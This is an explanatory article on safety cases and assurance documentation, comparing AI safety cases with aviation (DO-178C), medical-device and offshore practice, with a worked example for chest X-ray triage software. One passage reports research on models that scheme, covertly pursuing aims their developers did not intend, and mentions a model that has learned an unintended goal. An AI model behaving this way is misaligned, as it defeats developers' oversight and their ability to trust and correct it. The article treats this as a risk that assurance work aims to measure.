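# Safety documentation for AI systems, compared with aviation and medical-device assurance

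## What safety documentation is for

Safety documentation is the written material in which the maker or operator of a hazardous product explains why its risks are acceptable. Aircraft manufacturers, medical-device companies, and operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms produce it, usually because a regulator will not let them operate without it. It includes plans, test results, logs of known dangers and, in many industries, a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The broader term "assurance case" covers the same kind of document for any property, such as security.

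AI developers have begun to write comparable documents, especially for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the interest in safety cases for such models to 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a research programme on them. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, behaviour and safeguards at release, and risk reports, which periodically assess the severe risks from their models.

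### Thinking, checking and accepting risk

Engineers who must write down why a system is safe have to work it out first. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), then an official in Australia's offshore safety section, argued that this preparation matters more than the finished document. One operator he described had modified a 1970s oil platform to take an extra pipeline. While preparing its safety case, it noticed long runs of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. Another moved its crew's living quarters onto a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, after calculating how far away they had to be if a main pipe failed. These anecdotes come from a supporter of the method, but in both the operator found the problem itself.

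A written case also gives an outsider something to check. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system goes ahead. The reviewer has to check more than the document, though. Wilkinson reported well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose safety cases made conditions sound better than they were.

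Safety documentation also records who accepts the remaining risk. Under British Ministry of Defence practice, described in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety manual, a named person with delegated responsibility authorises the safety case report. The report summarises the safety case at a given moment, and the person who authorises it accepts the project's safety risks. It also provides an auditable record, which helps in an organisation where staff move on every few years. A safety case may also show that the system is not safe enough. The duty holder, the person answerable for the risks of operating the system, then decides whether to use it anyway.

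A safety case can fail on all three counts and still look complete. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the original manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and very few knew it existed. The safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session, with about 40% of the risks still not properly addressed, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

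Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". He still thought safety cases were invaluable, and he wanted attention on the decisions about which risks to accept and where to spend money on reducing them. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their authors would look for reasons why a system might be dangerous instead of assuming that it was safe, but the ministry kept the old name.

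### Hazard, risk and two kinds of check

The standard vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. An electric kettle can illustrate the terms.

A **hazard** is a potential source of harm, and harm means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. The boiling water in a kettle is a hazard. A **hazardous event** is an event that can cause harm, such as a toddler pulling on the dangling cord and tipping the kettle over. **Risk** is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability here depends on how often a toddler is near a hot kettle, how often one pulls the cord, and whether someone, such as an adult within arm's reach, can prevent or limit the injury.

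The maker can now reduce the risk, following an order of priority set by ISO/IEC. Changes to the design come first, then guards, then information for the user, because guards break and people ignore leaflets. A shorter cord is therefore better than a locking lid, which is better than a printed warning. **Residual risk** is the risk that remains after all these measures, such as the risk that someone pours boiling water over their own hand.

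**Verification** means checking that the product meets its written requirements. If the maker has specified a cord no longer than 75 centimetres and a lid that stays shut when the kettle falls over, a technician measures the cord and knocks the kettle over. **Validation** means checking that those were the right requirements, given how people really use the product. A kettle that passes verification would still fail validation if families plug it into an extension lead, because it can then stand anywhere on the worktop with its cord dangling within a toddler's reach. ISO/IEC would class using the extension lead as reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could readily have predicted.

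Large projects need evidence that they have met their safety requirements and that those requirements are valid. The two are easy to confuse, and ASEMS calls for separate proof of each. Airliner software that does what its specification describes can still be unsafe if the specification is wrong. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, observed that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems that engineers then implemented in software.

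A safe system can still carry some risk. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. They advise standards writers to avoid using "safety" as an adjective where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Measurement alone cannot settle whether a system is safe. Someone has to judge that the residual risk is low enough, which is why the safety document should be signed.

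### Rules and goals

Regulators have two broad ways of getting such documents from companies, and Wilkinson illustrated both with British factory law. One is prescription, in which the rule spells out the task. Regulations of 1965 on power presses, for example, forbade anyone to use a press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 took the other approach. It provided that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced" and left the factory owner to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

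Prescriptive safety rules usually begin with an accident. After a broken pumping-engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in 1862 and 204 miners suffocated, Parliament required at least two outlets for every seam. Such rules are clear and easy to inspect, but they are based on past accidents and suit new machines only to the extent that those machines resemble old ones. As technology grew more varied, committees of engineers stopped dictating particular fixes and began to write prescriptive standards, which list the activities a careful developer carries out and the records those activities produce. Rushby points out that these standards specify the evidence but leave out the argument. The committee presumably had reasons for thinking that this evidence was enough, but the standard does not state them.

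Under goal-based regulation, by contrast, the regulator sets the safety goal, and the company chooses its own evidence and argues in a safety case that it has met the goal. The approach developed in Britain, where the nuclear industry was writing safety cases for its reactor designs by the late 1950s, following the Windscale accident of 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 gave the practice a legal basis. According to the nuclear regulator ONR, licences under the Act require a plant to have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens generalised the idea, arguing that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, that regulations should set goals, and that precautions should be proportionate to the risk, taking cost into account. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 followed.

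The offshore oil industry relied on an older system of work permits until 1988, when an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases, and regulations of 1992 made them compulsory. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the Ministry of Defence revised Defence Standard 00-56 in January 2005, dropping mandated processes and requiring suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments. The Nimrod safety case dates from the same years, so the change in requirements did not by itself produce better thinking.

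The most striking figure in favour of the goal-based approach comes from the British offshore industry, where, according to Rushby, reportable accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade of its adoption. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases in general are effective. Many people also credited the prescriptive power-press rules with a dramatic drop in accidents, though Wilkinson suspected that active inspectors deserved much of the credit. Rushby favours safety cases but worried that a one-off argument gets far fewer critical readers than a standard that a whole industry has scrutinised.

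In practice the two approaches mix. Wilkinson noted that once the regulator has accepted a safety case, it becomes an offence to operate the plant in any way other than the case describes, so the company has in effect written detailed rules for itself.

Two prescriptive standards matter most for software:

- **DO-178C** covers software aboard aircraft; RTCA, an American body that writes aviation guidance through volunteer committees, issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. Aircraft and equipment makers rely on it because aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept it as a way of meeting their rules on software.
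- **IEC 62304** covers the development and maintenance of medical-device software, including software that is a medical device in its own right; the International Electrotechnical Commission first issued it in 2006. Device makers rely on it to show regulators, among them the US Food and Drug Administration, that they have kept that work under control.

Both leave engineers much freedom in choosing techniques, but they count as prescriptive because they specify in advance what a project must do and which records it must keep.

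### Two kinds of AI system

In every tradition, a company has to say what its product is for. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, held that nobody can argue for safety without considering the context of use, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* adopts this view for British military aircraft. The manual also explains why airlines can do without one overall safety case. Commercial flying happens in a stable, well-understood setting, so the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline can each argue for their own part, but military flying varies too much for that approach.

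AI systems differ in the same way, and more sharply. Some are machine-learned components inside regulated products. Engineers train this software on examples instead of programming it by hand, and each component does one job. One example is a program that marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays for a doctor to review. Its maker can follow the procedure that ISO/IEC recommend almost line by line. The users are hospital staff, and the intended use can be stated in a sentence. A foreseeable misuse is running the program on children's X-rays when it was trained only on adults'. The main hazardous event is a missed fracture, and the maker can estimate how often that happens by running the program on X-rays with known diagnoses. The estimate holds only to the extent that those X-rays resemble the ones the program will process in hospitals, but the maker can at least specify which scanners, patients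 and bones need to match.

For frontier models, the procedure runs into trouble at its first step, because anyone with an account is a likely user. Where a supplier gives no instructions, ISO/IEC define intended use by "generally understood patterns of usage". For a general-purpose assistant, those patterns include most of what people do with words and computers, so nobody can complete the list of hazards. People also disagree about what counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a somewhat different goal from the one its developers intended. It is unclear whether that is a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

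Developers can still document a good deal, but about different things. Buhl and colleagues suggest describing the setting by who can reach the model, how, and with which safeguards running, instead of listing tasks. They consider only catastrophic harms, and their sample case no longer applies once later improvements make the model more capable than the case allows for. This kind of documentation does not link test results to a rate of harm in the world. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A new training method cut scheming from over 10% of test runs to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues treat the remainder as a residual risk that the developer may accept. But to turn those percentages into a risk in the ISO/IEC sense, the developer would also need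 to know how often real users put the model in comparable situations, and how bad the results would be.

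## How a safety argument is built and written

In a safety case's argument, smaller claims support larger ones and evidence supports the smallest. Two reference texts explain how to write one. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines and names the parts of an assurance case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines a way of drawing the argument and gives advice on constructing it. An author can follow both and still argue badly. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, and SCSC warns that putting an argument into its notation does not make it true.

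### Building the argument step by step

SCSC's advice follows a method from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis and applies it to a fictional factory press. The first step is to state the top claim, which everything else in the argument has to support. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the top claim for the press is "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". "The machinery has interlocks" would be a poor top claim because it leaves open whether the interlocks reduce the risk enough.

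The second step is to specify the system and its setting, because readers cannot judge a safety claim without knowing which machine it covers, how people operate it and where. For the press, this means citing documents that describe its design, its operation and the plant where it stands. SCSC leaves "acceptably safe" undefined at this level, reasoning that the argument underneath will show what it means. That is risky, because an author who defines safety last can fit the definition to the test results. ISO/IEC/IEEE's examples of background information include a list of tolerability targets, one for each hazard, and it is better to write that list before the results come in.

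The author then needs a list of hazards, which comes from a separate hazard analysis. The press has three: the plunger can trap an operator's hands, and the drive machinery can trap the hands or the upper body. The argument is only as good as this list. One of SCSC's examples assumes that the list is complete, but an assumption is by definition a statement that the argument does not support. Another treats completeness as a claim that needs its own evidence, which takes more work but is much more convincing.

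After identifying the hazards, the author splits the top claim into smaller claims that are easier to support. For each of the press's hazards, the author claims that the design deals with it sufficiently. In a second branch of the argument, the author claims that the press complies with the relevant safety regulations and standards, which shows that a goal-based argument can use prescriptive rules.

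Splitting by hazard is common, but there are other moves. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps from them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, list five:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by hazard, by component or by phase of operation.
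- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, such as "safe" with a maximum rate of injury.
- Substitution carries a claim over from one thing to an equivalent thing, for example from a computer model of a machine to the machine.
- Calculation derives a claim from others by arithmetic or formal proof.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim directly to a test, review or analysis.

Each split needs a stated reason, because some splits look valid but aren't. Rushby gives the example of an aircraft, which is not safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. A timing claim is easier to split. If three subsystems respond within 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole system meets a limit of 10 milliseconds, provided the links between them take no more than the remaining 1 millisecond. Bloomfield and Rushby would record that proviso as a side-claim, a condition that must hold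 for the split to work.

Sources disagree about how tight the reasoning should be. Bloomfield and Rushby want the sub-claims and side-claim together to guarantee the claim above them, and they want authors to flag any step that falls short. ISO/IEC/IEEE's definition of an assurance case also calls for a "sound" argument, in the logician's sense that the premises are true and the conclusion must follow. SCSC accepts that safety arguments are generally inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. Few arguments about real machines will meet the stricter standard, but aiming for it is useful because an author who asks what would guarantee the conclusion usually finds the missing condition.

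Writers keep splitting claims until each one is small enough for a document to support directly. ISO/IEC/IEEE require four things for each item of evidence: the document or data itself, the scope in which it applies, its uncertainty (including how far to trust its source), and the assumptions behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the measured claim, which describes the evidence, from the useful claim, which describes what follows from it. For example, it takes a further step to get from the measured claim "The inspector found a cage around the drive belts" to the useful claim "The cage keeps hands away from the drive belts."

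If the evidence does not fully support a claim and no more is available, SCSC advises weakening the claim and then reviewing every claim that depends on it, which may mean weakening the top claim too. Some authors have to work upwards from the start, because a project has produced years of test reports and no argument. They work out what each report shows and build the argument from those findings. SCSC recommends this approach only to people with experience, and warns them against bending the evidence to fit the claims they need.

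Finally, the author records assumptions and doubts. An assumption applies to everything beneath the claim or step it belongs to, so a false one can invalidate a whole branch of the argument. Doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters, are reasons a claim, its evidence or a step might be wrong, and the author should record the answer to each. Authors should do all this while the design can still change. ISO/IEC/IEEE recommend starting at the earliest stage of a system's life, and Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for AI that start at release and rely on the developer not having found anything wrong.

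### Two ways to draw it

Authors can write a safety argument as plain text, and ISO/IEC/IEEE do not require a diagram. But most use one of two diagram notations, because a diagram shows which claims support which.

Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, comes from the University of York, where researchers developed it in the early 1990s. It has six elements:

- A **goal** is a rectangle containing one claim, in a full sentence.
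- A **strategy** is a parallelogram explaining how the goals below it support the goal above, usually in a phrase such as "Argument by addressing all identified hazards".
- A **solution** is a circle containing a reference to an item of evidence.
- A **context** is a box with rounded ends that defines a term or points to background information.
- An **assumption** is an oval marked A, containing a statement that the argument takes as given.
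- A **justification** is an oval marked J, giving the reason for choosing a particular claim or strategy.

Two kinds of line join them. A line with a solid arrowhead means "supported by" and runs from a goal down to whatever supports it. A line with a hollow arrowhead means "in the context of" and runs sideways to a context, assumption or justification. A small hollow diamond beneath a goal shows that the author has not yet developed the argument for it. Loops are not allowed, because a goal may not support itself, even indirectly. A dashed arrow represents an objection, called a challenge, and a cross over an element shows that a challenge has defeated it.

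Adelard, the British company that developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), defines its three main elements in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. A claim is a statement that can be assessed as true or false. An argument describes the approach to supporting a claim, such as "argue by considering safety of subsystems". Evidence is a reference to a document, such as a reliability report. Claims can contain background information, so CAE has no separate element for context. Side-claims are attached to the argument.

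The part of the press argument that deals with hands and drive machinery looks like this in the two notations:

| Role | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Goal: The design sufficiently reduces the risk of the drive machinery trapping hands | Claim: the same sentence |
| Background | Context: Press design documents | Text inside the claim |
| Reasoning | Strategy: Argument over the cage in place and the cage disturbed | Argument: Hands cannot reach the machinery while the cage is in place, and the machinery stops if anyone disturbs it |
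| Condition | Assumption: No gap in the cage admits a hand | Side-claim: No gap in the cage admits a hand |
| First support | Goal: A safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts | Sub-claim: the same sentence |
| Evidence for it | Solution: Inspection report | Evidence: Inspection report |
| Second support | Goal, with a hollow diamond: The press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage | Sub-claim, still without evidence |

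SCSC's diagram has no strategy or assumption here, so the wording of those two rows is only one possibility. The condition about gaps is a claim in CAE, so readers will expect evidence for it. In GSN, an author can state it as an assumption without giving evidence for it, or make it a goal instead.

Rushby found the notations similar overall. The shapes differ, the arrows in CAE point upwards, and CAE puts more emphasis on the reasons for each step, while GSN emphasises the overall structure. He objected to the practice in GSN of omitting strategies that seem obvious, because different readers may then fill in different reasons. He wrote that CAE did not allow this, but Adelard permits a direct link between claims when the reasoning is straightforward or the audience knows it well, so neither notation requires an author to explain every step.

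The context element can also mislead readers. In another of SCSC's examples, the goal is the claim that a control system is acceptably safe, and the context beside it reads "Control System Definition". Rushby reports three readings of such a context: that the system in use matches its definition, that the definition is extra information, or that it merely explains what "control system" means. He favours the last. A reader who takes the first will believe that someone has compared the real system with its definition, even though this may not have happened.

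### A worked example: flagging collapsed lungs

A collapsed lung happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and it can quickly become life-threatening. Several companies sell software that checks chest X-rays for signs of it and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's reading list. In this example, a hospital wants to install such a program in its emergency department and has to write a safety case.

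The records of real products show how precisely an author can fix the setting. The FDA's record for one product, qXR-PTX-PE, covers X-rays of adults. Innolitics' *SmartChest*, a copy of the regulator's record for another, specifies patients aged 18 and over and frontal views, taken from the front or the back. A third product, described in Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage*, only marks the X-ray in the reading list and does not alert a doctor directly. The hospital's program works in the same way, and its top claim is:

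*Version 2.1 of the program is acceptably safe for moving frontal chest X-rays of adults with a suspected collapsed lung up the emergency reading list at this hospital, where a radiologist reads every X-ray.*

Until now, radiologists have read the X-rays in order of arrival. The hospital defines "acceptably safe" to mean that the program must not make any patient with a collapsed lung wait longer than before. The author then splits the top claim, that the program is acceptably safe, into a separate claim for each hazard.

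| Hazard | Sub-claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The program misses a collapsed lung | (a) It flags at least 85% of collapsed lungs at this hospital. (b) A patient whom it misses waits no longer than before. | (a) Test on 619 X-rays; comparison of those X-rays with the hospital's own. (b) Records showing that a radiologist reads every X-ray. |
| 2. A doctor takes a missing flag as an all-clear | Doctors read unflagged X-rays as carefully as before. | Screen designs with no "normal" label; training records; a second reading of 500 unflagged X-rays. |
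| 3. False flags lead doctors to ignore flags | Doctors still open flagged X-rays promptly after months of use. | Log of flags and response times from a three-month trial. |
| 4. The program fails, or receives X-rays it cannot handle | The list goes back to order of arrival if the program stops. The program rejects side views and children's X-rays. | Disconnection test; test on 200 unsuitable X-rays. |

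The hospital is imaginary, but the test under hazard 1 uses real figures. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to American regulation from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that a product called BriefCase was tested on 619 chest X-rays, 139 of which showed a collapsed lung. It flagged 94.2% of those 139 and missed the other eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from 89.9% to 97.8%, so a claim of "at least 90%" would go slightly beyond the evidence, while 85% leaves some margin.

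That measured claim covers only the 619 X-rays tested. The hospital needs a claim about its own patients, which holds only if their X-rays are similar to those in the test. The product in Innolitics' record, for example, was tested on 1,708 X-rays from an American research collection and from institutions in India. A hospital elsewhere would need to compare scanners, patients and the severity of cases, or run its own test, so the table lists the comparison as separate evidence.

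Hazard 2 is the foreseeable misuse of treating an unflagged X-ray as proof that the patient has no collapsed lung. According to Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System*, the maker of another product states that its program is not intended to rule out a collapsed lung. A sentence in the instructions does not show that tired doctors will remember it, so the hospital has a second radiologist check a sample of unflagged X-rays.

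Hazard 3 needs evidence from a trial in the hospital, because the 619 test X-rays can't show how doctors will respond to flags there. More than a fifth of those X-rays showed a collapsed lung. BriefCase correctly left 90.8% of the others unflagged, so it raised 44 false flags against 131 correct ones, and about three flags in four were right. If only one in 100 X-rays at the hospital shows a collapsed lung, then out of 1,000 X-rays the program would flag about nine of the ten real cases and about 91 patients without one, and fewer than one flag in ten would be right. Doctors may respond quite differently to flags that are usually wrong.

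The split by hazard also needs a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete and that all the sub-claims hold for the same version of the program at the same setting. Otherwise, the author could prove the sub-claim for hazard 1 at a sensitive setting that catches nearly every collapsed lung and the sub-claim for hazard 3 at a cautious setting that raises few false flags, even though no single setting would satisfy both.

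Step 1(b) is flawed, even though its evidence is good. The hospital's records show that a radiologist still reads every X-ray, but the program changes the order of reading. Moving some patients forward moves the others back, so a patient whom the program misses can wait longer than before.

Suppose a patient's X-ray joins a list behind 60 others. The radiologist reads one every three minutes, and new ones arrive at the same rate. If the radiologist read them in order of arrival, the patient would wait three hours. But the program flags about one in ten new X-rays, and those go to the front, though most of the flags are false alarms. An unflagged patient would then wait three hours and 20 minutes. If the program missed that patient's collapsed lung, it would have delayed the diagnosis by 20 minutes.

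SCSC calls this kind of objection "undercutting" because the premise is still true, but another fact means the conclusion no longer follows from it. In SCSC's example, a driver is doing 80 miles per hour and so must be breaking the speed limit, unless the road is private.

More evidence that radiologists read every X-ray would not help, so the author has to change the claim. The hospital could support a claim that missed patients wait at most 30 minutes longer than before and that no X-ray waits more than four hours. The evidence would be waiting times from the trial and a rule in the list software that brings forward any X-ray nearing the limit. The hospital also has to drop its original target, because a program that reorders a list cannot meet that target unless the program catches every case.

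Safety arguments for AI often compare the system with existing practice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many AI systems are judged against humans or older systems that nobody formally certified. Here the comparison favours the program overall. Out of every 100 patients with a collapsed lung, about 94 might be seen within minutes instead of hours, and about six would wait somewhat longer. That seems a good trade, but someone at the hospital has to decide whether to make it, and the first version of the argument would have hidden that choice from them.

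### Faults of form

Some faults are visible from an argument's structure alone. A frequent one is a claim that rests directly on evidence, with no stated reasoning. Feakins and colleagues found this fault in a published safety case template for AI models, which uses evidence alone to support the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Test results cannot establish such a broad claim without an explanation of what the tests covered and why a model that fails them could not carry out a novel attack some other way. SCSC gives a plainer example, in which the claim that a plant has several layers of protection rests on a document called "Plant design". The reader has to guess which layers the author meant, and adding intermediate claims that name them would fix this.

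There can be a similar gap between two claims. "The press is safe" does not obviously follow from "a cage surrounds the drive belts". The argument needs a claim between them about the hazard of trapped hands, or the reader will not be able to follow it.

Other faults put a statement where nobody will check it. A strategy should only describe the reasoning, so SCSC proposes testing whether the claims still form a complete argument when every strategy is removed. If they do not, the author has hidden a claim inside a strategy, where it has no evidence. Authors also misuse context. In one of SCSC's examples, the analysis behind a claimed failure rate below one in a million per year is in a context box, although it is evidence and needs the same scrutiny as any other evidence. In another, a context box contains "System has no common mode failures", which is a large assumption because it means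 that no single cause can disable several parts at once.

The wording of claims can also cause problems. Some writers put a whole paragraph in one box, and it usually contains several claims with support for only some of them. Others write short but ambiguous sentences. SCSC finds at least five correct readings of "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", including one about the requirements and one about the process of writing them.

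Software can catch some of these faults, such as loops and claims with no support. It would miss the faulty step in the X-ray argument, because that step has a clear claim, real evidence and a valid place in the diagram.

### What a complete safety case contains

ISO/IEC/IEEE divide an assurance case into three parts: the top claim with its argument, the evidence, and a report that introduces and indexes the case. In practice, a reader should be able to find ten things in it, and the X-ray program shows what goes wrong when each is missing.

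- **Scope** states the use and setting that the claim covers. Without it, another department may start using the program on children, and nothing in the document will tell them to stop.
- **System description** identifies the version, its settings and its connections to other equipment. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the tests were on the program that the hospital is running.
- **Hazard log** is a running list of hazards, with the causes, the measures against each and the state of the work. Without it, "all identified hazards" has no definite meaning, and a hazard that a nurse reports in March may have disappeared by June.
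- **Argument** connects the evidence to the top claim. Without it, reviewers receive a pile of reports and have to do what SCSC calls "industrial archaeology" to work out what each is supposed to show.
- **Evidence index** gives the title, version and relevant section of each document. Without it, reviewers cannot easily check that the evidence exists, or that it supports the claim above it.
- **Assumptions** are the conditions that the argument takes for granted, such as a radiologist being on duty all night. Without a list, a manager can cut the night shift without knowing that the safety case depended on it.
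- **Limits** describe where the system performs poorly within its scope. The program might miss more cases when patients are X-rayed lying down, for instance. ISO/IEC/IEEE expect limits to carry over into training and user guidance, and if nobody writes them down, the doctors will discover them from their patients.
- **Residual risk** needs a plain statement. Without one, the person who approves the program does not know that they are accepting longer waits for about six in every 100 patients with a collapsed lung.
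- **Named owner** is the person who answers for the case and has the authority to act on it. Without one, a doctor who notices that flags have become less reliable has nobody to tell. A signature is not enough if the owner is far from the work, as the Nimrod showed.
- **Change history** records what changed in the system, its setting and the safety case, and when. Without it, test results for version 2.1 can end up supporting version 3.0, and nobody will notice that the evidence is about a different program.

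## What DO-178C requires aircraft software makers to document

A company that follows DO-178C produces most of the contents of a safety case, but it does not have to write the safety argument. It works through a fixed list of objectives, such as showing that the source code complies with the detailed requirements, and keeps evidence that it has met each one. The standard also describes activities for meeting the objectives, but the company may substitute its own if the aviation authority agrees.

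DO-178C is optional in principle in the US, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) specifies that a company choosing it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) takes the same position for Europe, where any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

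### From aircraft failures to software levels

Early in an aircraft's design, the manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed or misbehaved. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts the resulting failure conditions into five classes by severity and limits how often each may occur. The worst failure condition that a piece of software could cause or contribute to determines its development assurance level, from A to E.

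The table matches these classes with the number of objectives at each level and the test coverage required. The objective counts come from Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, and the coverage requirements come from Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. A later part of this section explains the coverage requirements.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Objectives | Test coverage of the code |
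|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | 69 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Statement coverage |
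| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | None |

The FAA exempts single failures of an airliner's wheel brakes that only lengthen the stopping distance, because another rule already prevents them from more than doubling it. The exemption does not cover brakes that come on by themselves. Late in the take-off run, this could leave the aircraft too slow to take off and too fast to stop before the end of the runway. If the manufacturer classes this failure as catastrophic, all the software that controls the brakes is Level A, except less critical functions that partitioning keeps from interfering with the rest.

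The limit of one in a billion applies to the failure condition, and nobody tries to show by testing that the software meets it, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA also says that complex systems can have too many internal states to test them all. It therefore accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process meant to keep errors out, which is stricter where an error would do more harm. A Level A program has been through the strictest process, but its failure rate is unknown.

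DO-178C leaves the choice of software level to the separate safety assessment. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the standard's reasoning, describes what happens when that choice is wrong. If software that could bring down an aircraft is developed at Level D, its makers are more likely to introduce serious errors and miss them. Developing software with only minor effects at Level A wastes a lot of money.

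The largest jump is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. At Level D, the company checks the finished program against its high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. At Level C, it must also document and check the detailed design and the source code. Level B adds seven objectives: three on whether the requirements and design suit the computer that will run the program, three on whether engineers can verify the design and code, and one on test coverage. Level A adds only two, a stricter form of test coverage and a check on any machine code the compiler adds that has no counterpart in the source code.

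The higher levels also require more independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. For example, the engineer who wrote the brake code can't sign off its review. Quality assurance must be independent at every level. According to Holloway and Graydon, Level B also requires independence for 13 verification objectives, including the checks that requirements are accurate and that code complies with them. Level A requires it for more objectives.

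### The records and what they are for

DO-178C defines 22 kinds of records, which it calls life-cycle data. The table groups them roughly in the order a project needs them.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | What is the software for, what is its level, and how will the company meet the objectives? |
| Plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance | Who will do what, in what order and with which tools? |
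| Standards for requirements, design and code | What house rules will the engineers follow, for instance on risky features of the programming language? |
| Software requirements data | What must the software do? |
| Design description | How is the program organised, and what must each part do? |
| Source code, executable code and configuration data | What did the programmers write, and what will run on the aircraft? |
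| Trace data | Which requirement is each piece of code for, and which tests check it? |
| Verification cases and procedures | How will the company test each requirement? |
| Verification results | What did the reviews, analyses and tests find? |
| Problem reports | What went wrong, and what did the company do about it? |
| Configuration indexes | Exactly which files make up this release, and which compiler and tools produced it? |
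| Configuration management and quality assurance records | Did people follow the plans? |
| Software Accomplishment Summary | Did the company do what it planned, and which problems are still open? |

The company sends the authority the certification plan, the index of the software's files and the accomplishment summary. It must produce the rest on request, along with anything else the FAA needs to confirm that the company has met the objectives. Most of the evidence therefore stays at the company, where auditors check samples of it.

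The certification plan comes first so that the authority can object to the company's proposed methods before the company has spent years using them. The accomplishment summary comes at the end of the project and compares what happened with what the company planned. It must also list known problems that the company has not fixed, and this list is the closest thing in these records to a statement of residual risk.

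All of DO-178C's configuration management objectives apply even at Level D. Holloway and Graydon explain why the rest of the evidence depends on configuration management. Unless every version has an unambiguous label, nobody can be sure which program a test result belongs to. Without a system for reporting problems, someone may notice one and then forget about it. The compiler needs a version number too, since a different version might turn the same source code into slightly different machine code.

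### One requirement, from the aircraft to the code and back

If a wheel is locked when it touches the runway at landing speed, its tyre can burst. Brake systems can prevent this by ignoring the pedals until the wheel is turning. But on a flooded runway a wheel may slide across the water without turning, so the brakes also need to work once the aircraft has been on the ground for a while. An imaginary project might record this as follows:

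- System requirement S-12: The braking system shall brake a wheel if, and only if, the pilot is pressing the pedal and either the wheel is turning or the aircraft has been on the ground for three seconds.
- High-level software requirement H-40: The same rule with exact signals and limits. "Turning" means faster than 30 knots, and "on the ground" means that the sensor in the landing gear has detected the aircraft's weight without interruption.
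- Low-level requirement L-40.1: Every 10 milliseconds, add one to a counter if the sensor detects weight, and otherwise reset the counter to zero. The aircraft has settled when the counter reaches 300.
- Low-level requirement L-40.2: Open the brake valve if *pedal AND (turning OR settled)*.
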